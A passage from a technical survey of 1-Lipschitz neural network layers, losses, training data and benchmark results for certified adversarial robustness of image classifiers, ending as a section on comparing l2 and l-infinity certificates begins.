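is orthogonal. In two dimensions, A has the rows (0, a) and (−a, 0), and Q has the rows

(1 − a², −2a) / (1 + a²) and (2a, 1 − a²) / (1 + a²).

With a = 0.5, the rows of the matrix are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Each row has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the two are perpendicular. The matrix rotates the plane by 53 degrees. The matrix inversion takes the most computation.

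The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal too:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

For the same A, the matrix exponential has the rows (cos 0.5, sin 0.5) and (−sin 0.5, cos 0.5), a rotation by 0.5 radians. Computing it requires no matrix inversion, but a program has to truncate its power series. Stopping after A²/2 gives the rows (0.875, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.875), which lengthen every vector by 0.8%. A layer that uses too few terms can therefore slightly exceed the Lipschitz bound of 1. Neither the Cayley transform nor the exponential can produce a reflection such as diag(1, −1).

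LOT, short for layer-wise orthogonal training, computes

Q = V(VᵀV)^(−1/2)

from a free matrix V. This is the orthogonal matrix closest to V, which is also the limit of Björck's iteration. LOT finds the inverse square root with ten rounds of Newton's method.

BRO (block reflector orthogonal layer), introduced in 2025, uses

Q = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. It reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves perpendicular vectors alone, so lengths do not change. The only matrix to invert is VᵀV, which is small if V has few columns. BRO reaches only reflections of this kind, but successive layers can combine them into other orthogonal maps.

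### From matrices to convolutions

Making a convolution orthogonal is harder, because its outputs depend on overlapping patches of the image. Orthogonalising the kernel as if it were an ordinary matrix does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Singla and Feizi (2021) note in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* that earlier attempts gave loose bounds or took too much computation for large networks.

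*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) avoided both faults with block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP), which builds a kernel from simple steps. Each step uses a projector, a matrix that keeps the part of a pixel's channel vector lying in some subspace and removes the rest. The step leaves that part in place and moves the rest to the neighbouring pixel. The two parts are perpendicular, so total length does not change. Combining k − 1 horizontal steps, k − 1 vertical steps and one orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels gives an orthogonal k × k convolution. The 2k − 1 matrices come from Björck's iteration.

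These convolutions fall into separate families according to how many dimensions their projectors keep, and gradient training cannot move from one family to another. Li and colleagues proved that any such convolution on n channels has an equivalent on 2n channels whose projectors all keep exactly half the dimensions, so doubling the number of channels lets training stay within one connected family.

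Another approach uses the Fourier transform. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution becomes multiplication by a separate matrix at each spatial frequency, with one row and one column per channel. The convolution is orthogonal when each of these matrices is unitary, the complex equivalent of orthogonal. The convolutional versions of Cayley, LOT and BRO apply their formulas to each matrix separately. For a 32 by 32 image, symmetry leaves about 512 matrices to make unitary in each layer. Converting the result back to an ordinary kernel would produce one as large as the image, so these layers keep using Fourier transforms after training.

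The skew-symmetric exponential carries over more directly. SOC, the layer of Singla and Feizi, applies one skew-symmetric convolution L repeatedly and adds up the results:

x + L⋆x + (L⋆L⋆x)/2 + …

It first scales L so that its norm is at most 1, then uses five terms in training and twelve afterwards. The terms shrink at least as fast as 1/j!, so those beyond the twelfth are negligible. Each layer requires several convolutions, both in training and when the finished network classifies an image.

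### Rescaled and residual layers

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, gave up exact orthogonality in exchange for an explicit bound. Their AOL layer multiplies a free matrix P by a diagonal matrix D with entries

Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2),

and they proved that PD never has a spectral norm above 1. Because each column gets its own factor, AOL turns diag(2, 0.5) into the identity, whereas spectral normalisation leaves the second direction at 0.25. Columns that are not perpendicular add to the sum and so shrink one another. If P has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the singular values of PD are 1 and 0.41. Training can recover the lost slope by making the columns perpendicular, and the learned matrices do end up close to orthogonal. For a convolution the same sum runs over the kernel convolved with itself, so no iteration is necessary.

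The convex potential layer (CPL) of Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, is a residual block with the activation built in:

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

The layer is 1-Lipschitz, unlike an ordinary residual block. Where the set of active units is fixed, the subtracted term acts as a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so subtracting it from the identity gives a matrix with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. The convolutional version replaces W and Wᵀ with a convolution and its transpose and estimates ‖W‖ by power iteration.

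Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, brought spectral normalisation, orthogonal layers, AOL and CPL into one framework and derived a further layer from it. Their SLL layer computes

x − 2PD² ReLU(Pᵀx + b),

with D as in AOL. It keeps CPL's residual form but replaces the single factor 2/‖W‖² with a separate one for each hidden unit. (The original also has a learnable diagonal matrix Q, which adds no freedom that P and b lack.)

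ReLU is also less limiting in residual layers. With W = 1 and b = 0, CPL computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which is −|x|. No plain 1-Lipschitz ReLU network can represent this function, but a single CPL layer can because the shortcut carries the gradient past the inactive unit. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. Brau and colleagues describe the general question as open for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers.

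### Memory, speed and certified accuracy

Papers on these layers used networks of different sizes and trained them for different lengths of time, so the layers can't be ranked by their published scores. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested seven of these layers in the same convolutional architecture, with MaxMin activations and the same loss. They trained networks of four sizes, from 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, for 24 hours each and tuned the learning rate and weight decay on held-out training images.

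The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at ℓ2 radius 36/255 for the best size of each layer. The second column shows how many epochs a medium-sized network completes in two hours on CIFAR images. Imagenette contains larger photographs in ten easily distinguished classes.

| Layer | Epochs in 2 hours | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 367 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
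| BCOP | 94 | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 70 | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |
| CPL | 522 | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 11 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | not given |
| SLL | 353 | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| SOC | 201 | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |

SOC did best on both CIFAR datasets, with CPL close behind, and LOT did best on Tiny ImageNet. CPL trained fastest and did best on the larger photographs of Imagenette. Prach and colleagues therefore recommend CPL for general use, and SOC when computing time is plentiful. SOC lost its lead on Imagenette, where each of its repeated convolutions has to cover a much larger image. AOL, BCOP, CPL and SLL instead rescale or construct the kernel itself, which takes little computation compared with applying it to a large image.

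The layers differ more in memory use than in accuracy. A 3 by 3 convolution with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 image has about 37,000 weights. By the formulas of Prach and colleagues, training such a layer requires storing roughly 180,000 values for AOL's weight calculation, 6.3 million for Cayley's and 168 million for LOT's. The largest LOT network did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory. SOC needs little memory for its weights but stores the intermediate images of all five convolutions.

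After training, the final weights of most layers can be computed once and stored. AOL and BCOP then run as fast as an ordinary convolution, so they suit applications that need fast classification. CPL and SLL still apply two convolutions per layer.

The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) attributes the differences in accuracy mainly to how easily a layer can leave its input unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC have a shortcut that lets them do this. AOL and LOT start training close to the identity, while BCOP and Cayley do neither. When layers other than the identity alternate with MaxMin, the outputs for different images tend to move closer together, and close scores give small certified radii. MaxMin does not have this effect after an identity layer, because sorting a pair that is already sorted changes nothing. The explanation fits CPL and SOC well but SLL poorly, since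 SLL has a shortcut and still trails LOT on all three datasets of small images.

The experiments also suggest that gradient attenuation is not a problem for every layer that permits it. AOL, CPL and SLL only cap the Lipschitz constant at 1, yet Prach and colleagues saw no sign that their gradients vanished. Attenuation was severe in the Sandwich layer, which places a ReLU between two jointly constrained matrices. In a small test network, its gradient shrank from 0.18 at the last linear layer to 0.0000003 at the first convolution, and they left it out of the main comparison.

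### Limits in ℓ∞ distance, and SortNet

All these layers control ℓ2 changes. For ℓ∞ changes, a unit that computes a weighted sum is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proved that networks made of such units, with an activation applied to each unit separately, certify a much smaller radius than they should be able to.

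The logical function "or" shows the problem. Suppose an input has d values, each 0 or 1, and belongs to the positive class if at least one value is 1. Inputs of different classes are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so the best possible radius is 1/2. The 1-Lipschitz score

max(x₁, …, x_d) − 1/2

achieves it on every input.

Suppose we start from the all-zero input and switch each of its d values to 1 in turn, keeping the others at 0. For any unit of a standard network, let the total be the sum of the absolute changes that these d switches cause in the unit. An input value has a total of 1, since only one switch affects it. A weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1 cannot have a higher total than the largest among the units it combines, and a 1-Lipschitz activation cannot enlarge any change. The output's total is therefore at most 1, whatever the network's depth or width, so at least one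 of the d switches changes the score by no more than 1/d. The score has to cross zero between the inputs before and after that switch, so one of the two gets a certified radius of at most 1/(2d). With only two input values, the best guaranteed radius is 1/4 instead of 1/2, and with thousands of pixels it is close to zero.

MaxMin is not subject to this limit because the maximum of two units can have a total equal to the sum of their totals. But each MaxMin layer can at most double the total, so reaching the full radius takes at least log₂ d such layers, or twelve for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

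Zhang, Jiang and colleagues responded with SortNet, in which sorting is part of every unit. A unit adds its own constants b to all its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and forms a weighted sum:

wᵀ sort(|x + b|), with the absolute weights adding up to at most 1.

None of these operations increases ℓ∞ distance. If all the weight in w is on the first entry, the unit returns the largest |xᵢ + bᵢ|, so a single unit computes the maximum in the example above.

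Sorting separately for every unit would make training very slow. SortNet therefore fixes the weight of the i-th largest value at (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1, and estimates the weighted sum by random sampling. It keeps each value with probability 1 − ρ, sets the rest to zero and takes the maximum. The largest value is kept with probability 1 − ρ. If it is not, the second largest becomes the maximum with probability 1 − ρ, and so on. The average of this maximum is exactly the weighted sum, so no sorting is necessary. SortNet's lead over the interval-trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 comes from this design.

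### LipNeXt: orthogonality inside the optimiser

The ℓ2 constructions above recompute their weights from free parameters at every training step, and the gradient must pass through that calculation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removes this step by storing orthogonal matrices directly and using an optimiser that only moves them to other orthogonal matrices.

An ordinary gradient step subtracts a multiple of the gradient G from the weight matrix X, and the result is generally no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt's method instead multiplies X by a small rotation. It takes the skew-symmetric part of XᵀG, scales it by the negative learning rate to get A, and sets

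X ← X exp(A).

Both factors are orthogonal, so their product is too. The optimiser Adam additionally divides each entry of the update by a running measure of its past size. This keeps A skew-symmetric, because mirrored entries differ only in sign and get the same divisor. (The algorithm that Hu and colleagues print leaves out the multiplication by Xᵀ, without which the update is not skew-symmetric. Their equation for plain gradient steps includes it.)

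Computing a full matrix exponential at each step would be too slow, but large networks train with small learning rates, so A is usually tiny. When the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses only I + A + A²/2. It adds one or two more terms for larger values and computes the full exponential when the value is 1 or above. In the two-dimensional example, stopping after A²/2 lengthened vectors by 0.8% at a = 0.5, but at the 0.05 limit it lengthens them by less than two parts in ten million. Over 100,000 steps, errors of that size could still add up to 2%, so the optimiser replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of each epoch.

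LipNeXt also stabilises training by adapting lookahead, a technique that every few steps moves the weights halfway back to where they were before those steps. The midpoint of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, so LipNeXt adds up the recent updates A, returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the sum as one rotation. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, a version with 256 million parameters certified 73.2% of the images. It certified 72.3% without the correction after each epoch and 72.4% without lookahead.

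Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update that works directly on convolution kernels, and LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts that move information between pixels. In each block, a quarter of the channels shift by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of the four directions, and the rest stay in place. Values that leave the image on one side re-enter on the other, so a shift only rearranges values and preserves length.

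Hu and colleagues justify this choice with a theorem. A convolution that treats each channel separately and wraps around at the edges preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly change its sign. The printed proof relies on an unproved equality, and the theorem fails on very small images. On a row of three pixels, for example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length. For a kernel of width k, the theorem does hold on images at least 2k − 1 pixels wide. In one dimension, if such a kernel had more than one non-zero entry, one could shift it against itself until only the first and last of these entries overlapped. Preserving length would require their product to be zero, which is impossible because both are non-zero.

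A complete LipNeXt block adds a learned value p for each position to the image X and then computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels, and S is the shift. Because R differs between blocks, the shift acts on different combinations of channels in each one. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. It preserves the gradient's length, and if it took the absolute value of only half the channels, it would equal MaxMin up to a rotation before and after. At the end, the network reduces each channel to its L2 norm over all positions, which is also 1-Lipschitz.

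The shift matters far more than the choice of activation. In the same CIFAR-10 test, removing the shift lowered certified accuracy from 73.2% to 53.6%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 67.4%. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel erases information about a feature's position. Replacing the absolute values with MaxMin lowered certified accuracy by only half a point.

Training a LipNeXt block takes only matrix multiplications and shifts, which modern hardware can run in 16-bit arithmetic. BRONet, the network built from BRO layers, needs complex numbers for its Fourier transforms and cannot take full advantage of 16-bit arithmetic. On eight GPUs, an epoch on ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

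## Choosing the loss, data and size of a 1-Lipschitz image classifier

A 1-Lipschitz network certifies an image within a radius equal to its margin divided by √2. The usual CIFAR-10 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 need margins of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, and a radius of 1 needs 1.41. Making the layers 1-Lipschitz does not produce such margins. Multiplying all the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by 0.001 keeps it 1-Lipschitz and leaves its predicted classes unchanged, but makes every certified radius a thousand times smaller.

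### Why the loss has to reward wide margins

Whether cross-entropy prevents such tiny margins depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose we multiply the scores of a two-class network by 100 before computing the loss. A margin of 0.05 then counts as 5, which gives a loss of only 0.007. Further training on this image does little to widen the margin, although the certified radius is just 0.035. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to the margin can give certified radii that are correct but close to zero.

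Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, showed how strongly certified accuracy depends on this scale. They trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with a loss that divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant. With the constant at 0, the overall size of the scores doesn't affect the loss, and the network reached 93.2% clean accuracy but 0.0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. With the constant at 0.1, small scores raised the loss, and the same architecture reached 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy.

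Cross-entropy on unscaled scores does better. A network trained this way in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) certified 62.1% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255. The drawback of this loss is that its gradient is not much smaller for sufficient margins than for narrow ones. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the margin has size 0.50 at a margin of 0 and still 0.31 at 0.8, so training keeps working on images that the bound already certifies far beyond the benchmark radius.

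### The hinge loss and the offset loss

The simplest loss that targets a radius ε is the hinge loss,

max(0, √2·ε − margin).

This loss is zero for every image certified at ε, so it does not push the margin beyond the target. Its gradient with respect to the margin has the same size for all other images, including those that the network gets badly wrong.

Cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature is a smooth version of this. It subtracts an offset m from the correct score, divides all scores by a temperature t and multiplies the resulting cross-entropy by t:

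t · CrossEntropy(softmax((F(x) − m·e_y)/t), y).

Here F(x) is the vector of scores, y is the correct class, and e_y is a vector with 1 in position y and 0 elsewhere. Lipschitz-margin training instead adds a constant to every wrong score, which has the same effect as the offset. As t approaches 0, the loss becomes the hinge loss with m in place of √2·ε.

Suppose an image scores 0.6 for the correct class and 0.4 and 0.1 for two others. Its margin of 0.2 gives a certified radius of 0.141, just enough to certify it at radius 36/255. Prach and Lampert usually set both m and t to 0.25. The offset lowers the correct score to 0.35, which is below the second class's 0.4. Dividing the three scores by 0.25 gives 1.4, 1.6 and 0.4, and softmax turns these into probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The cross-entropy is −log 0.39 = 0.95, so the loss is 0.25 · 0.95 = 0.24.

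The gradient has size 0.61 for the correct score, 0.47 for the nearer rival and 0.14 for the other. Training therefore raises the correct score and lowers the nearer rival's score more than the other's. If the scores later reach 1.0, 0.2 and −0.1, the margin is 0.8 and the gradient for the correct score drops to 0.13. Under ordinary cross-entropy it would drop only from 0.59 to 0.44. The offset loss gives the largest gradients to images near or below the required margin, and the temperature sets how gradually the gradient shrinks above it. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy further.

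### EMMA: a separate target for each rival class

GloRo's extra class depends only on the closest rival, the wrong class nearest to overtaking the correct one, and with many classes that rival keeps changing. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that over the first 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, more than 30% of the images had a different closest rival from one epoch to the next, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Training may therefore widen the margin over one rival while the margin over another shrinks.

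Their loss, EMMA (efficient margin maximisation), raises every wrong score by its own amount before computing the cross-entropy. For a wrong class i, let dᵢ be the correct class's lead and Kᵢ the Lipschitz constant of that score difference. EMMA adds

min(dᵢ, Kᵢ·ε) if dᵢ is positive, and 0 otherwise.

The gradient calculation treats these additions as constants. For the example image, let ε = 72/255 and Kᵢ = √2, so that no addition exceeds 0.40. The nearer rival trails by 0.2, so its score rises to 0.6 and ties with the correct class. The other trails by 0.5, so it receives the full 0.40 and its score rises to only 0.5. The gradient now has size 0.34 for the nearer rival and 0.31 for the other, so training lowers both scores at once.

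If an incorrect class scores higher than the correct one, EMMA adds nothing to the incorrect class's score, so the network is first trained to classify the image correctly. Once the correct class scores higher, the target radius grows with its lead until it reaches ε. A fixed offset requires the full margin from the start, even on images that the network still misclassifies.

EMMA's measured advantage was small but grew with the number of classes, which fits the explanation about changing rivals. Compared with GloRo's two-part loss in the same network, EMMA raised certified accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

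### Logit annealing: less effort on easy images

The training loss for some earlier 1-Lipschitz networks subtracted γ times the margin from the cross-entropy for every correctly classified image. Lai and colleagues object that this term switches on abruptly when an image becomes correctly classified and that its gradient dominates on easy images. The second objection depends on taking the gradient with respect to the predicted probability. With respect to the scores, the gradient has a constant size of γ, though this means it doesn't shrink as the margin widens.

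For BRONet, they proposed the logit-annealing loss

−T · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset ξ from its score and dividing all scores by T. They used T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks as an image becomes easier. In the example, the gradient for the correct score has size 1.31. For an image that leads both rivals by 1.8, it is 0.49. Without the factor, the two values would be 0.95 and 0.72, so the factor shifts effort from wide margins to narrow ones.

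Replacing plain cross-entropy with this loss in a small network built from BRO layers raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.1% to 63.4% at 36/255 and from 29.2% to 32.6% at 108/255. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. It is unclear how much of the gain in certified accuracy comes from annealing, since the new loss also introduced the offset and the temperature. Lai and colleagues tried values of β from 1 to 7 on CIFAR-100, and certified accuracy at 36/255 varied by less than 0.3 points. They did not report a run with β = 0, which would have isolated the effect of annealing. But in the medium-sized BRONet, the loss lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%.

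### More training images

More training data has raised certified accuracy much more than these changes of loss have. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at 36/255. Training longer on the same images helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.

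They also proved that a robust classifier can need far more data than an accurate one. In their construction, an arbitrary rule assigns one of two classes to every combination of several coordinates, each equal to 1 or −1. One more coordinate is tiny, and its sign gives the class. A classifier can be perfectly accurate using only the tiny coordinate, but a tiny change to that coordinate then flips its prediction. A robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule, which requires training on a large share of the combinations, and the number of combinations doubles with each added coordinate.

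CIFAR-10 partly resembles this construction. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the total variance. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still classified 85% of the test images correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network reached only 9% certified accuracy, even on its training images. Ordinary classifiers can thus use patterns too faint for a robust classifier to rely on.

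A shortage of data also explains the gap between training and test results. Without data augmentation, a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network certified almost every CIFAR-10 training image at radius 1 after 3,000 epochs, but did far worse on test images. This is evidence against the view, held by Lai and colleagues among others, that such networks perform poorly mainly because they cannot represent complex enough functions. Prach and Lampert still expect larger networks to help once there is much more data.

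New labelled photographs are expensive, so several groups generate extra training images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, gained up to 5.28 points on CIFAR-10 with generated images. They reached a certified accuracy of 69.05% at ℓ2 radius 36/255 and 41.78% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, where SortNet had reached 40.39%. Networks with a large gap between training and test accuracy gained most. Adding one million images mostly closed that gap, as did adding five or ten million.

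*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) used a better image generator and discarded the fifth of its images that a separate classifier rated least convincing. It also added orthogonal dense layers to LiResNet, a residual network by some of the same researchers. The enlarged network reached 87.0% clean and 78.1% certified accuracy at 36/255. The generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, but the filtering classifier had first been trained on 940 million other images, so the result draws indirectly on far more data than CIFAR-10 contains.

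Lai and colleagues retrained this network without generated images, and its certified accuracy fell about eight points to 69.8%. Their generated set for CIFAR-10 has four million images. Adding these to the 50,000 real ones doubles the data more than six times, so the gain is about 1.3 points per doubling instead of five. Some slowdown is unavoidable as accuracy approaches its ceiling, but generated images may also be less useful than real ones.

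### Results from 2021 to 2026

The table runs from Cayley and SOC, both from 2021, to LipNeXt. The figures come from Lai and colleagues and from the LipNeXt paper by Hu and colleagues, except those for LiResNet on ImageNet, which come from the original LiResNet paper. Accuracies are in per cent, and a dash means the comparison does not include that radius.

| Images | Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Certified, radius 1 |
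|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley | 21 | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 | – |
| | SOC | 27 | no | 76.3 | 62.6 | 36.0 | – |
| | CPL | 236 | no | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 | – |
| | AOL | 136 | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 | – |
| | LiResNet | 83 | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 | – |
| | BRONet | 68 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 | – |
| | LipNeXt | 64 | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 | – |
| | LipNeXt | 256 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | – |
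| | LiResNet | 83 | yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 53.1 | – |
| | BRONet | 68 | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 | – |
| | LipNeXt | 256 | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 54.9 | – |
| | LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 | – |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 86 | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | – | – |
| | BRONet | 86 | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| | BRONet | 86 | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| | LipNeXt, trained for 36/255 | 2,000 | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |
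| | LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 2,000 | no | 41.0 | – | – | 22.4 |

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 has risen by 20 points in five years, but only a small part of the gain comes from better layers. SOC scored almost four points higher in a comparison under equal conditions by Prach, Brau and colleagues than in the published result listed here. Lai and colleagues tried seven kinds of convolutional layer in the LiResNet architecture, keeping the loss and generated images the same. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%, even though memory limits forced them to use fewer layers of some kinds.

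### What larger networks improved

Adding layers used to lower certified accuracy. In the LiResNet experiments of Hu and colleagues, doubling a plain convolutional network from 6 to 12 blocks lowered its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.0% to 59.2%, and training with 18 blocks did not converge. LiResNet's blocks add a convolution's output to its input with no activation in between, so one can compute the Lipschitz constant of the whole block instead of bounding it by the convolution's constant plus 1. Tripling the depth of LiResNet from 6 to 18 blocks raised its certified accuracy, but only from 65.5% to 66.6%.

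LipNeXt has gained more from width. Hu and colleagues trained 32-block versions on 400 ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at radius 1. Widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels multiplied its parameters by 16 and raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameters added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 blocks at a width of 2,048 brought no further improvement. Among models with a billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best.

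On the full ImageNet, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and by 1.3 points at radius 1. BRONet trained with two million generated images has less than a twentieth of the largest LipNeXt's parameters, yet its certified accuracy at 36/255 is only half a point lower. Its clean accuracy is almost five points lower.

On CIFAR-10, a larger network can lose certified accuracy by overfitting. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.0, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6. When Hu and colleagues enlarged the network further, clean accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to the small training set. With generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters improved certified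 accuracy at all three benchmark radii, though by only 0.9 points at 108/255.

### The cost of larger radii

Certifying images at larger radii takes wide margins, and gaining them on some images means misclassifying others. CPL and AOL have almost the same certified accuracy at 36/255. At 108/255, AOL certifies 16 points more, but its clean accuracy is seven points lower. AOL's certified accuracy of 49.0% at that radius is the highest in the table without generated images, although LipNeXt has much higher clean accuracy.

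The table's two ImageNet results for LipNeXt come from two separately trained models. Hu and colleagues set the largest radius used in training to 1.5 times the test radius. Training for radius 1 requires margins seven times as wide as for 36/255, and clean accuracy drops from 57.0% to 41.0%. LipNeXt still does much better at radius 1 than LiResNet, which reached 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy.

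Some of the decline in certified accuracy at large radii may come from looseness in the certificate. Lai and colleagues attacked the medium-sized BRONet on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. At a radius of 36/255, certified accuracy was 69.9% and adversarial accuracy was 76.1%. At 108/255, they were 40.4% and 62.6%. The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures, and the gap between them grew from about 6 to 22 points.

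## Checking and comparing certificates

A certified accuracy depends on the distance measure, the radius, the test images and the program that computed it, so the classifier with the higher score is not always the more robust one. The score can also be wrong if the bound used to compute it is too low or the program contains an error.

### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii

For a change δ to an image with n pixel values,

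‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞.

The first two quantities are equal when only one value changes, and the last two are equal when every value changes by the same amount. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √n is about 55.4. The table shows the largest radius that each certificate guarantees in either distance.

| Certificate on CIFAR-10 | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 2/255 | 2/255 |
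| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 36/255 | 0.65/255 |
| ℓ2, 108/255 | 108/255 | 1.95/255 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 1 | 4.6/255 |

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of less than one brightness level. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows changes of ℓ2 length up to 1.74, over twelve times 36/255, but it does not allow a single pixel value to change by 9/255, which the ℓ2 radius does. Neither perturbation set contains the other, so the 35.8% that AD-CERT certified at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 and the 73.2% that LipNeXt certified at ℓ2 radius 36/255 cannot be ranked.

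An ℓ2 certificate also guarantees a smaller ℓ∞ radius, which makes some comparisons possible. The largest LipNeXt certified 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ2 radius 108/255, so it also certifies at least 55.8% at ℓ∞ radius 1.95/255. AD-CERT certified 65.1% at the slightly larger ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Interval-based training therefore has the better proven result for ℓ∞ changes of this size, although LipNeXt's certificate also covers many other changes. Lipschitz methods do better for ℓ2 distance. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues at ℓ2 radius 36/255, the best Lipschitz method certified 60.7% of the images and IBP certified 23.4%.

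Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used such a conversion to compare Lipschitz certificates with DeepPoly, a verifier based on linear relaxations. The networks came from GloRo training, which favours the Lipschitz bound. DeepPoly had the easier task, because it had to certify only the ℓ∞ set that fits inside the ℓ2 ball covered by the Lipschitz certificate. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, DeepPoly still certified only 49.4% of the images, against 79.5% for the Lipschitz certificate, so the Lipschitz certificate clearly did better. On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly certified 41.3% and the Lipschitz certificate 36.0%, which is harder to interpret because DeepPoly's higher score is for the easier task.

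Scores at the same distance and radius may still measure different things. Some papers report the share of images with a certificate, whether or not the predicted class is correct. For the CIFAR-10 network in Murray's comparison, this share was 46.1%, ten points above its certified accuracy. The radius also depends on the scale of the pixel values. If a program divides them by 0.25 before classification and measures the radius on the scaled values, the same change to the image appears four times as large. Tuning on the test images also inflates a score.

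### Randomized smoothing at equal radius

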